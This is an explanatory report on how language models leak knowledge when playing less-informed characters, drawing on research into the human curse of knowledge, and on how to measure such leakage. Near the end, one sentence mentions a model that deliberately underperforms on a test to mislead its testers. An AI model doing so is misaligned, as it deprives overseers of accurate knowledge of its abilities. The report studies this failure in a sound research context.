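# The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models Playing Less-Informed People

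## The curse of knowledge in people, and how models play characters

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging or portraying someone who knows less. Psychologists described it in people, and something similar happens when language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play a character. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) opens with an example from a game. A character who understands no Spanish overhears two mechanics mention, in Spanish, a mirror in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said, and the character replies that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse. The game had given the Spanish sentence to the language model that writes this character's lines, along with a note of the languages the character speaks. The model could read the sentence, and it had the character report what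 the mechanics said even though the character could not have understood them.

The same difficulty arises when a model plays a pupil who has not yet learned fractions, a physician of 1850 or a voter who never follows the news. This report calls any person a model plays, real or invented, a character. The portrayal fails if the character uses knowledge that only the model could have. The difficulty is also relevant to an argument in AI safety that a model made to simulate humans will stay within human abilities.

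### Hindsight, forecasts and a moved violin

The first experiments on the curse of knowledge in people studied hindsight. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students in Israel short accounts of real events, such as the fighting between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group wasn't told how the event ended. Each of four other groups was told that a different one of the outcomes had occurred, so most of these groups received a false report. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been in light of the account. In one set of English-speaking students, those without a report put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told that an outcome had occurred gave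 it a higher probability than those without a report, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Fischhoff's other two experiments come closer to role-play. In one, 80 students read how each event had ended and had to answer as they would have without knowing. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than uninformed students had, which was not significantly less than the 10.8-point difference found without that instruction. In the other, students had to guess the answers of fellow students who did not know the outcome. Those who had read an outcome guessed that their peers would rate it 8.7 points higher than students who had read none guessed. Fischhoff concluded that people either do not notice how knowing the outcome has changed their judgement or cannot undo the change.

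That conclusion now looks too strong as a general rule. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The success is a 2021 study of 890 people by Chen and colleagues, who repeated the "as if you did not know" experiment and found a mean effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first judged an outcome in hindsight gave it 58.85%, and the figure fell to 49.22% when they were told to judge from foresight. The drop was about as large as the usual bias, so some people can put an outcome aside when asked, at least in some settings.

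Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) made the name "curse of knowledge" widely known in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, and credit it to Robin Hogarth. Economic theory had usually assumed that a well-informed trader can work out what a less-informed one thinks. To test this, Camerer and colleagues had 51 business students forecast the 1980 earnings of eight companies from investment reports. Other students saw the same reports with the actual earnings included and guessed the first group's average forecast, earning a dollar for each guess within 10 percent. Despite the payment, their guesses were biased towards the actual earnings, and telling them the right answer after each guess did not help. The paper expresses this bias as the weight, normally between zero and one, that informed people put on their own information. It fell by about half when students traded assets that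 paid out according to the first group's forecasts. Students who had never seen the actual earnings guessed the same forecasts without this bias, so it came from the extra information rather than the difficulty of the task.

Susan Birch and Paul Bloom extended the idea to false beliefs in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007). Developmental psychologists commonly ask young children where a person will look for an object that was moved without that person's knowledge. Birch and Bloom gave adults a version of this task. A girl named Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four, so that a red one ends up where the blue one had been. Participants stated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container, rather than choosing just one.

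| What participants learned about the violin | Chance that Vicki looks in red first | Chance that she looks in blue first |
|---|---|---|
| Denise moved it to "another" container | 23% | 71% |
| Denise moved it to the red container | 34% | 59% |

Vicki has the same information in both rows. Another group learned that the violin was in a purple container, which stood in a different place from Vicki's original hiding spot. Their ratings of the purple and blue containers did not differ significantly from the uninformed group's. Birch and Bloom took this to mean that private knowledge distorts the judgement only when it points to something the other person might plausibly do.

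*Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) repeated this well-known study seven times with larger samples and estimated the effect of knowledge at 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.469 in the original. In one of the seven, ratings of the red container also rose among people who knew that the violin was in the purple one, and among people who had heard nothing about Denise moving it. Knowledge of the true location cannot explain either rise. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt think the effect is probably real but too small to matter much in everyday perspective-taking. Children may be more prone to it. In *Children Are Cursed*, an earlier paper by Birch and Bloom, the younger children in a group aged three to five showed more of the bias than the older ones. The children misjudged another person's knowledge only when they knew more than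 that person.

### Too much reliance on oneself, or too little evidence about others

Psychologists have explained the curse of knowledge in people in two ways. The more familiar explanation is that people start from their own knowledge and do not suppress it enough when judging what someone else knows. The other is that struggling with a question is a rough sign that others will struggle too, and people lose that sign once they learn the answer.

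In the first experiment of *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022), 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what share of other students would know each answer without having studied it. They went through the list three times. Their own score rose from 43% to 88%, and their average estimate for the others rose from 53% to 57%. The true figure, from a separate sample of 100 students, was 44%. They also became worse at telling hard questions from easy ones, as the correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

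Tullis and Feder then compared how heavily the students relied on their own experience (whether they had answered correctly, and how fast) with how informative that experience was about difficulty. If the students were failing to suppress their own knowledge, they should have relied on their experience more than was justified, and increasingly so as they learned. They did rely on it too much in the first round, but after that their reliance fell faster than the experience became less informative. In a later experiment, Tullis and Feder reduced this reliance directly, and the estimates did not improve. They conclude that the learners lacked useful cues about novices.

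*Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, a review of research on judging other people's learning, fits this account, since it reports that judges tend to overrate learners they have little information about. The explanations call for different remedies. Better self-restraint would cure a failure to suppress one's own knowledge, but it would do little for someone who has no idea what a beginner finds hard and needs evidence about beginners instead. Studies that Tullis and Feder cite found that the bias remained despite warnings, instructions to take the other person's perspective, and financial rewards and penalties, which at least counts against the idea that people are simply careless.

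### How a language model comes to speak as someone

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Formally, it is a conditional distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it, and repeats. Training on a vast body of human writing adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside its neural network, so that it predicts the next token as accurately as possible.

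Information can therefore enter an answer by two routes. Parametric knowledge is what the model stored in its weights during training, and it ends at the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which there is no training data. In-context knowledge is what is in the text the model receives. Here, a model "knows" something only in the sense that the information is available to it by one of these routes. The Spanish example involved both, since the sentence about the mirror was in the context and the ability to read it came from the weights. A game developer can easily delete the sentence, but has no comparably easy way to remove Spanish from the model.

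After this first training, a model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it further on requests paired with suitable responses, and often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which favours responses that people rate highly. The role itself comes largely from the prompt. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain that a chatbot's conversation begins with a passage, hidden from the user, that describes the chatbot's role. The model then continues the conversation as someone fitting that description plausibly would. A persona prompt can describe any other character in the same way, for instance by stating that the speaker is a medieval blacksmith who cannot read.

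Next-word prediction pushes a model somewhat toward respecting such limits. Every document has an author who believes some things and not others, so a model predicts the rest of a document better if it infers the author's beliefs from the beginning. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) showed this with a small network and 10,000 artificial documents, each a list of ten statements. About a third of the authors believed a set of statements A, a third believed a different set B, and a third believed everything in both. The documents didn't state the author's type, but a simple classifier could identify it from the network's internal state at the fifth statement with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-authors, it kept to A 89% of the time and otherwise wrote like the authors who believed both sets.

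This is about the simplest case of writing from fewer beliefs than one has available, and the network mostly managed it. It had the advantage of training on thousands of documents by authors who believed only A, and few invented characters leave such a record. Andreas also gives an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf drop in a vacuum chamber. If the text calls Pat a physicist, the model has Pat predict that both will fall at the same rate. If Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model has Pat expect the bowling ball to land first, then immediately adds that this is wrong because the chamber contains no air. Pat's belief is limited to Pat's experience, but the narration draws on more than that, which is normal in a story. In a line of dialogue, the correction would have to come from Pat.

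So we need to distinguish the model from the character. Andreas points out that the toy network had no consistent beliefs of its own, only those of whichever author it was imitating. Shanahan and colleagues call the model together with its sampling procedure a simulator, and the characters simulacra. A character can appear to have beliefs and aims. The simulator has none, but it has at least the combined capacities of all the characters it can produce. It also doesn't settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a chatbot playing twenty questions, which may name a different object each time the user regenerates its final answer, as long as the object fits the earlier answers. On this view, the model has to keep working out what a character doesn't know from the text as the conversation goes on, rather than entering a state of ignorance and staying in it.

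Shanahan and colleagues also imagine a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and that names France, the 2018 winner, as champion. That answer is wrong for an up-to-date assistant but right for a character living in 2019. This model can play the character without suppressing anything, because its weights don't contain the later result. A model trained after the 2022 final would have to give the same answer despite having learned that Argentina won.

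### Where the comparison with people is loose

Zhang uses the psychologists' term because models show a similar outward pattern, in which information the character lacks shapes what the character says. The causes may differ. Zhang suggests one unrelated to human psychology, which is that fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports things the characters failed to notice. A model that draws on the whole scene would then be following a pattern found in much of its training text. Instruction tuning may add to the effect, since it rewards complete and correct answers, and a model may also misread the description of its character.

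The tasks also differ. Fischhoff's students and the readers of the violin story gave numerical estimates, which their knowledge typically shifted by about ten points. None of them had to speak as the less-informed person, and the experiments do not show that people would blurt out a secret in that role. The shortage of cues that Tullis and Feder found in learners may not carry over to models either. A person who has learned an answer can no longer consult the experience of not knowing it. But a language model was trained on a great deal of text written by beginners or before some event took place, so its weights may contain evidence about less-informed people even when the characters it plays do not reflect it.

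When a model's knowledge comes from its context, a researcher can also remove the sentence that supplies it and ask the same model the same question again. Fischhoff could not make a student forget how the war in Nepal ended, so he had to compare that student with others who had never heard the outcome.

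## What it means to answer from someone else's knowledge

When a model plays a less-informed person, the standard is what that person would have answered. The model can fall short by giving away a secret, or by making its character so quiet or vague that no real person would talk that way.

### The answer the character would give

A character's restricted knowledge state consists of the facts and beliefs the character has, not those the model has. It contains errors as well as gaps. A physician of 1850 who has never heard of germs may blame a fever on bad air with some confidence. It also contains partial observations. In one of Zhang's scenes, a character can see that Alex puts something away but cannot tell what Alex is hiding, and should be able to say so.

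A faithful answer is one that the character might give from this state of knowledge, and there are usually several. A character who speaks no Spanish, when asked what the two mechanics said in Spanish, may shrug, guess from their tone of voice or joke about it. The target is therefore a probability distribution over answers, P(a | q, k, t), where a is an answer, q the question, k the restricted knowledge state and t the rest of the character, such as temperament and aims. A model is unfaithful if it refuses to answer, or has the character say that it can't possibly know, when the real person would have guessed.

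*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model represents English-language contexts between 1831 and 1930. On the hardest questions, it compares the model's answer with several true answers and strong wrong ones, rather than with a single correct answer. To guard against excessive silence, Zhang measures permitted use, the share of replies in which a character uses information it is entitled to have, for instance because it speaks the language or carries a working translator. A model that kept every secret by having every character plead ignorance would score zero on this measure.

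A character may know something and not say it. Andreas describes an utterance as the result of an intention, which depends on both the speaker's beliefs and desires. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a travel-planning task in which one party has a private list of ten preferences. When the other party opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?", the human participant and a pretrained model without instruction tuning both said they were fine. An instruction-tuned model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted places with outdoor seating that were careful about COVID. Across model families, instruction-tuned models averaged between 2.8 and 6.6 mentions of a preference per message, compared with 0.9 for people. These mentions weren't leakage, because the preferences were the character's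 own, but listing them in reply to a greeting was still a poor portrayal of a person.

### A weight on one's own belief

Camerer and colleagues put the curse of knowledge into a formula. Let X be the quantity in question, I₀ the information of the less-informed person, and I₁ the information of a better-informed person, who knows everything in I₀ and more. E(X | I₀) is the best estimate of X that I₀ supports. The better-informed person tries to guess that estimate and arrives at

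E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

This is a weighted average of one's own belief, with weight w, and the other person's belief, with weight 1 − w. If w is 0, the extra information has no effect. If w is 1, one treats the other person as knowing everything one knows. Probability theory requires w to be 0 because, by the law of iterated expectations, anyone who holds all of I₀ can work out the estimate it supports, and nothing else they know should change that estimate.

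Suppose that a ring is in one of two drawers and a character has no idea which, so the character's belief that it is in the left one is 0.5. The model has read that the ring is in the left drawer, which makes its own belief 1. If the model has the character put the chance at 0.8, then 0.8 = w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.5, and

w = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

The character's stated belief has moved 60% of the way from what the character would believe without the extra knowledge to the truth. Madarász (2012), in *Information Projection*, gives the same figure for the bias that Camerer and colleagues found in individual judgements.

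Such a shift can happen without any mention of the secret. One of the companies in the 1989 experiment, Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.37 a share in 1979. The investment report said that an acquisition had cut that figure by about 30 cents and that the impact should be smaller in 1980. Earnings in 1980 were $3.66. Camerer and colleagues suggest that someone who knows this may expect any reader of the report to add the 30 cents back and forecast about $3.67. But the 30 cents stand out from the rest of the report only because they explain the 1980 result, which the reader doesn't know. Similarly, a model that knows who committed a murder could have its detective dwell on the one clue that matters without saying anything that an honest investigator couldn't have said.

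Madarász points out that the formula describes only the average belief, not how beliefs are spread around it. He proposes a different model, in which people exaggerate the probability that others have seen their private information. If the true probability is p, they act as if it were (1 − ρ)p + ρ, where ρ runs from 0 to 1. For the ring, p is 0 and a ρ of 0.6 again gives an average belief of 0.8, but this model treats the character as fully informed 60% of the time and as ignorant otherwise.

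The two accounts predict different behaviour. Suppose the character opens the likelier drawer first and picks at random when the chances are even. Over 100 runs, a character with a steady belief of 0.8 in the left drawer opens it first every time. If the model instead treats the character as informed in 60 runs and ignorant in 40, the character opens the left drawer first about 80 times. A faithful portrayal gives about 50. A moderate shift in belief can therefore produce a complete shift in action, so a test that records only belief or only action may mislead.

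A person whose belief is closer to one's own is not always better informed, either. In Madarász's example, three people estimate the return on an asset, which lies between 0 and 1. The first has no other information and expects 0.5. The second has learned that the return is either 0 or 0.75, with equal chances, and so expects 0.375. The third knows that it is 0.75. The second person is better informed than the first, but their estimate is further from the true return.

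The formula also assumes that the better-informed party knows everything the other party knows. This holds for the ring, but a survey respondent knows her own rent and her quarrels with her landlord, and the model doesn't. When the model's answer differs from hers, the cause may be something only she knows, and w calculated from that difference would then mean little.

### Finding the uninformed answer

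The character's belief about the ring was 0.5 by stipulation, but in practice someone has to find out what the uninformed answer is. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, did this with 65 descriptions of a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Two models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered each question with and without the person's race and gender. Christian and Mazor measured the answers in logits, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A difference of 1.34 logits changes those odds by a factor of about four.

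| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B: distance from its blind answer | GPT-4.1: distance from its blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Race and gender, with a request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Race and gender, then a copy without them and a request to consider only the copy | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Both models moved further from the uninformed answer when asked for it. The copy without race and gender is the more instructive case. Christian and Mazor found no significant effect of race or gender on the answers there, but the answers still differed from those the models gave when they really lacked this information. A faithful answer has to match the uninformed one as well as be independent of the secret, since a model that said "yes" to every application would also be independent of it. Some of the difference may come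 from the wording of the requests, which the blind versions did not contain.

This method finds the answer the model itself would give without the knowledge. That answer matches the character's only if the model portrays the rest of the character well. If the model learned the knowledge in training, the uninformed answer has to come from another source, such as people who lack the knowledge or texts written before anyone had it.

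### When the character stands for many people

A researcher who uses a model in place of survey respondents wants the right spread of answers across a population. Say a question has four options, 30% of people know the correct one, and the rest guess evenly. The share of correct answers should then be

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.475

If 95% of a model's simulated respondents answer correctly, the model is using its own knowledge to answer for people who should be guessing. If none of them do, the model is withholding too much, which also shows that it can identify the right answer. People who guess are right a quarter of the time, and a model can avoid the right option across a large sample only if it can tell which one it is. In Camerer and colleagues' formula, with 47.5% as the uninformed figure and 100% as the informed one, a result of 95% gives a w of about 0.9 and a result of 0% gives about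 −0.9. They considered negative values possible but rare in people.

People who don't know an answer seldom guess evenly among the options. If 30% of people know the answer and a popular misconception leaves only one in ten of the rest choosing correctly, the share of correct answers should be 37%. The baseline therefore has to come from actual respondents, and intuition is a poor substitute. Madarász cites an experiment by Loewenstein, Moore and Weber in which 20% of uninformed people could spot the difference between two pictures. Participants who did not know the difference estimated that share at about 30%, while those who had learned it estimated about 55%.

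A model could also match the correct total of 47.5% while misrepresenting individual respondents, for example by giving everyone the same chance of being right on every question. Someone who knows one fact about the tax system probably knows others, so a sample without this pattern would mislead anyone comparing well-informed respondents with the rest.

### What choosing a speaker fixes

Kang and colleagues treat a pretrained model as a mixture over speakers:

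p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the conversation so far, and z is the state of a possible speaker, including emotions, beliefs and goals. For each possible speaker, we multiply the probability of that speaker given the conversation by the probability that the speaker would say u, then add up the results. The survey question is an example with two kinds of speaker. Those who know the answer make up 0.3 of the mixture and are right with probability 1, and those who don't make up 0.7 and are right with probability 0.25.

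To play a particular character, a model has to narrow p(z | c) to speakers like that character, which a description in the prompt can partly do. Andreas reviews an experiment by Lin and colleagues with questions whose most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. Attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of true answers from roughly 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the questions, so the choice of speaker affects which facts appear in the answers. However, Andreas interprets the change as one in the author's goals, and caring less about truth is different from knowing less.

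A short description also leaves most of z unspecified. Kang and colleagues note that a few demographic traits fit many different people, and that two runs from the same description may produce two people who contradict each other. For example, a 45-year-old nurse may or may not know what a central bank does. If the model has her explain it in one answer, that answer has to stay in the context for later answers to be consistent with it. Kang and colleagues recommend adding new traits to the context as they appear, or starting from a long life story. They argue that after instruction tuning, the personality in z depends much less on the context, because developers want the assistant to keep one consistent voice.

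The term p(u | c, z) poses a further difficulty because it includes the whole of c, whatever z is. This does no harm in an ordinary conversation, where both speakers have heard everything said so far. But a game prompt may include a private message that the character never received, and that message remains in c even if z is a speaker who hasn't read it. The faithful version would be p(u | c_z, z), where c_z is the part of the context that the speaker has access to. A model that learned mainly from shared conversations has had little opportunity to learn the difference between c and c_z.

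When the knowledge is in the model's weights, its ability to answer as a speaker of type z depends entirely on how well it has learned what such speakers say. Kang and colleagues report that pretrained models struggle to "unknow" things.

### Predicting a person and predicting text about a person

Researchers often say they condition a model on a character, meaning that they supply text that makes some continuations more likely than others. The model has learned to estimate which words come next in a document that begins like the prompt, although the phrase suggests that it estimates what a person would say given what she knows.

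*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference by comparing the whole process that turns events in the world into internet text and then training data to a camera. The model predicts what this camera records. A prompt therefore establishes only that certain words exist somewhere, not that they are true. For example, writing "New York Times" above an article does not establish that the article appeared on the newspaper's website. The model has to infer what sort of world and writer would have produced the words in the prompt.

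A prompt might state that Clara does not know the bridge will collapse tomorrow. Clara could not have written that sentence. Someone who knows about the collapse wrote it, and the same person usually writes the text that follows. That text may contain an ironic remark about the fine old bridge, or unease that Clara has no reason to feel. The more explicitly a prompt states a character's ignorance, the stronger the evidence that its author knows what the character does not. Andreas's example of Pat and the bowling ball, in which the narration immediately corrected Pat's mistake, fits this pattern.

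In the mixture formula, z describes the writer. In a transcript of a conversation, the writer is also the speaker. In a novel or film script they are different people, and the speaker's lines come from the writer's knowledge. Good writers allow for this but still let some anachronisms through. Shakespeare has a clock chime in *Julius Caesar*, and in *A Tale of Two Cities* Dickens puts his characters on the Dover mail coach ten years before it existed, according to a commentary from the radio station WFDD.

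Smaller slips are far more common. Schmidt (2012), in *Downton Abbey Anachronisms, Season Finale edition*, used books of known date to check whether each two-word phrase in an episode is more common today than it was when the drama is set. In an article about *Mad Men*, which is set in the 1960s, he writes that modern scripts set in that decade use "I need to" constantly, while books, films and television from the time use it at least ten times less often and prefer "ought to" (quoted on the blog Isegoria). Few viewers notice because, as the presenter of WNYC Studios' *Lexicon Valley takes on Mad Men* remarks, it just sounds to them like how people talk.

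If a prompt sets a scene in an office in 1963 and leaves it equally likely that the writer is from that time or from ours, a perfect predictor of text would average over the two and use "I need to" at least five and a half times as often as a writer of 1963. That would be correct, because training rewards a model for matching the text people write, including their slips. More data and a larger network would bring a model closer to that average, not to the 1963 rate that a perfect predictor of the office worker would use. Real models are not perfect predictors, but Zhang's finding that they leak nearly as much when they write a line as the scene's author is compatible with this account.

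One obvious response is to give the model text written by the people it is playing instead of text about them. Underwood (2025) reports in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that prompting a contemporary model with examples of period prose did not produce output in period style. Further training on a few hundred examples worked better, but probably not well enough to remove the risk of anachronism. Another option is to train a model only on historical text, so that it learns nothing from modern authors. In *Chronologic*, such models did best when Underwood and colleagues scored them by the probability they gave to candidate answers. When the models had to write their own answers, they could not compete with commercial models, which are also trained on later text.

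## What counts as a leak

A character's answer can be right without any help from what the model knows, and it can be wrong because of what the model knows. Whether knowledge has leaked is therefore a question about dependence. Suppose that the hidden fact had been different, while everything the character has seen, heard and learned stayed the same. If the character would then have spoken, acted or judged differently, the model's knowledge has leaked. With h for the hidden fact and the other letters as before, there is no leakage if

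P(a | q, k, t, h) = P(a | q, k, t, h′)

for every answer a and any two possible facts h and h′. Computer security has a similar requirement called noninterference, under which a user without clearance sees the same output whatever the secret data are.

One could also test for dependence by removing the information instead of changing it. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Did the Model Use That?* with texts that argue for a particular answer. They call a text influential if the model gives that answer with the text present and at most once in four attempts without it. By this rule, a text that merely supports what the model would have said anyway has no influence. But suppose a character tends to open the left drawer first, and the ring is in it. Removing the sentence about the ring may change nothing, but if the ring is moved to the right drawer, the character may open that one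 first.

Changing the fact also misses one kind of leak. A character may become evasive whenever the prompt contains a private message, whatever the message says. The message's existence has then leaked, even though its content has not, and only comparison with a prompt that has no message would show this.

Neither method works directly on knowledge in the model's weights, because researchers can't observe how the same model would speak if it had been trained in a world where Argentina lost the 2022 World Cup final. They use substitutes instead, such as invented products that resemble real ones, or models that never received the information.

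### Stating, acting and judging

The most obvious leak occurs when a character states a fact they shouldn't know. In an example from *Character-LLM* (2023), Vicuna 7B, an early open model, plays Cleopatra, and a user asks about the car she drove yesterday. She praises its leather seats and sound system.

A character may also act on a fact without mentioning it, for instance by going straight to the drawer with the ring. Lee, Lee and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) that this could distort tests of customer-service agents in which a model plays the customer. A simulated customer that acts on database entries a real customer could not see may be unnaturally cooperative and make the agent look better than it is.

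Leakage can also shift a judgement. Lee and colleagues told models to play survey respondents who had never heard of an item, such as a food additive. In a check with two models, the respondents always denied knowing the item. But in the survey itself, the respondents rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented items with similar names.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found such an influence in fiction. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the word, but when it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens. A model, usually the one that had written the stories, then read two of them and had to pick the one written with a given secret word. Random guessing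 would be right half the time, but for five of the seven models tested, the reader was right 64% to 79% of the time.

Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid every theme and image associated with the secret word. Claude Opus 4.6, whose word was "patience", wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at high speed. For six of the seven models, the reader now picked the wrong story more often than the right one. For GPT-5.4, the reader was right only 8.8% of the time. Avoidance is therefore also a form of leakage, because anyone who reversed the reader's choices for GPT-5.4 would be right 91% of the time.

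Searching the character's words for the secret can miss all of this. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) reports on a system in which one role reasons in private before another role speaks. The researchers planted random strings and absurd claims in the private text, and the second role never repeated any of them, whether or not a mask hid that text from it. They then altered the private text and measured how the probability of the second role's words changed. This test measured the influence at 54.4% without the mask and 13.6% with it.

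### Hard cases

A leak occurs when a character's belief depends on a fact that the character has no way of learning. If a character who doesn't know where the ring is correctly says "left", this is not a leak if the character would have said "left" wherever the ring was. Philosophers deny that a lucky guess is knowledge for a similar reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false, and a leaked belief meets this condition.

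A single reply cannot show whether a leak has occurred. Suppose a character who doesn't know where a ring is says "left" in 80 of 100 runs when it is on the left, and in 20 of 100 when it is on the right. The ring's location changes the rate of "left" replies by 60 percentage points, but nobody can tell which of the 80 correct replies were guesses.

Another awkward case is a Roman senator who correctly says he doesn't know what a smartphone is, but then leaks knowledge by describing its glass screen. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports real examples from models that were asked about American presidents while playing dead historical figures. One model had Marie Curie say that she didn't know who the 46th president was, ask her husband, and report that it was Joe Biden. On questions about the years after the character's death, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters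 disclaimed knowledge in 18.7% of replies, but about 60% of those replies gave an answer anyway. A test that records only whether the character professes ignorance would count those answers as successes.

ChatGPT's Cleopatra, also in *Character-LLM*, is a less clear case. She says that the concept of a car is foreign to her and then asks to hear more about "this modern invention". She could work out that a car is some kind of vehicle, since the user asked about one she drove, but she has no reason to call it modern.

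Some people were ahead of their time. The Roman writer Varro warned in 36 BC that swamps breed creatures too small to see, which enter the body through the mouth and nose and cause disease. In 1850 the English doctor Gideon Mantell speculated that invisible animal life causes many serious illnesses. A model that gives them these opinions leaks nothing, because both men held them without knowing of any later discovery, and would have held them even if the germ theory had turned out to be wrong. A typical physician in 1850 would blame a fever on bad air, but a model may reasonably have an occasional one suspect a living cause. If half of its physicians do, it is probably drawing on later discoveries.

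A character may also work out a fact from evidence. In an example from *Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Inspector Lestrade should not confirm Sherlock Holmes's deduction about a stranger's past, because he wasn't there when Holmes made it. If he had been, he could have reasoned from the same evidence. The definition allows for this by holding the character's evidence fixed. A detective who reasons only from the clues will accuse an innocent gardener if the clues point to him. If the model knows who did it, its detective may follow the good clues and dismiss the false ones with no reason to doubt them. A test therefore needs some scenes in which the clues mislead.

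A model can also make a character more ignorant than the person was. It might have a scholar in 1300 fear that ships will sail off the edge of the Earth, although almost every educated European of the time knew that the Earth is round. This portrayal is unfaithful, but it isn't a leak, because it reveals nothing the scholar wouldn't have known.

### Similar failures

Researchers often use the term "character hallucination", which is broader than "leak" because it also covers invented facts. *TimeChara* (2024) illustrates it with Julius Caesar talking about his favourite movie. In *CHARM* (2026), Han, Park and colleagues ask a model playing William Shakespeare who taught Beth Harmon, the heroine of a television drama, to play chess. The model should decline to answer. If it correctly names Mr Shaibel, the custodian, its own knowledge has probably leaked. *CHARM* counts that answer as a hallucination,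 along with wrong answers such as the president of the local chess club.

The difference affects how we read the results. On questions of this kind, GPT-4o chose an answer about 570 times after correctly classifying the person as unknown to the character in a separate run. Only 60 of those answers were true, well below what random choice among the four remaining options would produce. GPT-4o may have avoided the true option, or the wrong options may have sounded more like something the character would say. For GPT-5.5, 519 of about 640 such answers were true.

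Disclosing a user's private data is a similar kind of leak, and researchers can test for it in much the same way. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an experiment that changes only an invented person's income, setting it at $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000, to check whether an AI agent that must not pass on the income still picks a different product tier. However, an assistant may know the income and properly reply that it cannot share it, whereas in role-play such a refusal can itself be a leak, because a character who says "I can't tell you what the mechanics said" implies that he understood them.

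A model may also misjudge what the character knows. In Zhang's study, GLM-4.7-Flash stated in all 288 scenes that the character understood the foreign speech, so its characters were consistent with that mistake when they repeated the speech. Their words still depended on the hidden fact, so only a separate question about what the character knows can show whether the model misjudged the character's knowledge or judged it correctly and used the hidden fact anyway.

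A character can show a typical human bias without a leak. If a model plays one of Fischhoff's students who read that the British had won, its estimate of how likely that was should show the same hindsight bias. If the estimate also rose for a simulated student who had not read the outcome, that would be a leak. Like a model playing a less-informed person, a model that deliberately does badly on a test conceals what it knows, but it does so to mislead its testers rather than to portray someone.

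### What a sound test needs

Because characters can guess or infer correctly, a test needs a baseline for how often they would be right without the model's knowledge. Zhang gets one from pairs of scenes that differ only in the hidden fact. Research on memorised text shows how much a baseline can matter. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next ten tokens. Its success rate on passages outside its training data was about 24% of its rate on passages it had trained on. It must have predicted the tokens in the unseen passages, since it could not have memorised them.

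The researcher also has to check that the model has the knowledge it is supposed to hide. A model that can't read Spanish will keep a secret written in Spanish simply because it doesn't understand it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may give a wrong answer because it is hiding what it knows or because it doesn't know. Asking the model may not settle the matter, because it can work out a plausible answer about something it doesn't remember. The prompt in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) therefore asks for details that only memory could supply, such as the final score and venue of a match. Han and colleagues check for the knowledge by having the same model play Beth Harmon and asking her who taught her chess.

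A boundary-recognition check tests whether the model can state what the character knows. Han and colleagues ask a model playing Shakespeare whether he knows what a smartphone is and, in a separate run, what he usually does when its battery dies. If he denies knowing the device but recommends a charger, the model has failed to keep a boundary that it can recognise. The separate run matters because the first question could remind the model of the boundary. This check can't replace a test of behaviour, since the survey respondents in Lee and colleagues' study denied knowing the items they favoured in their ratings.

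Finally, a test has to measure whether a model uses the knowledge its character is allowed to have. For example, two models might each play characters who are asked 100 questions they could not answer and 100 they could.

| Invented example | Declines what the character could not know | Answers what the character could know |
|---|---|---|
| Model A plays its characters well | 90 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
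| Model B has every character plead ignorance | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

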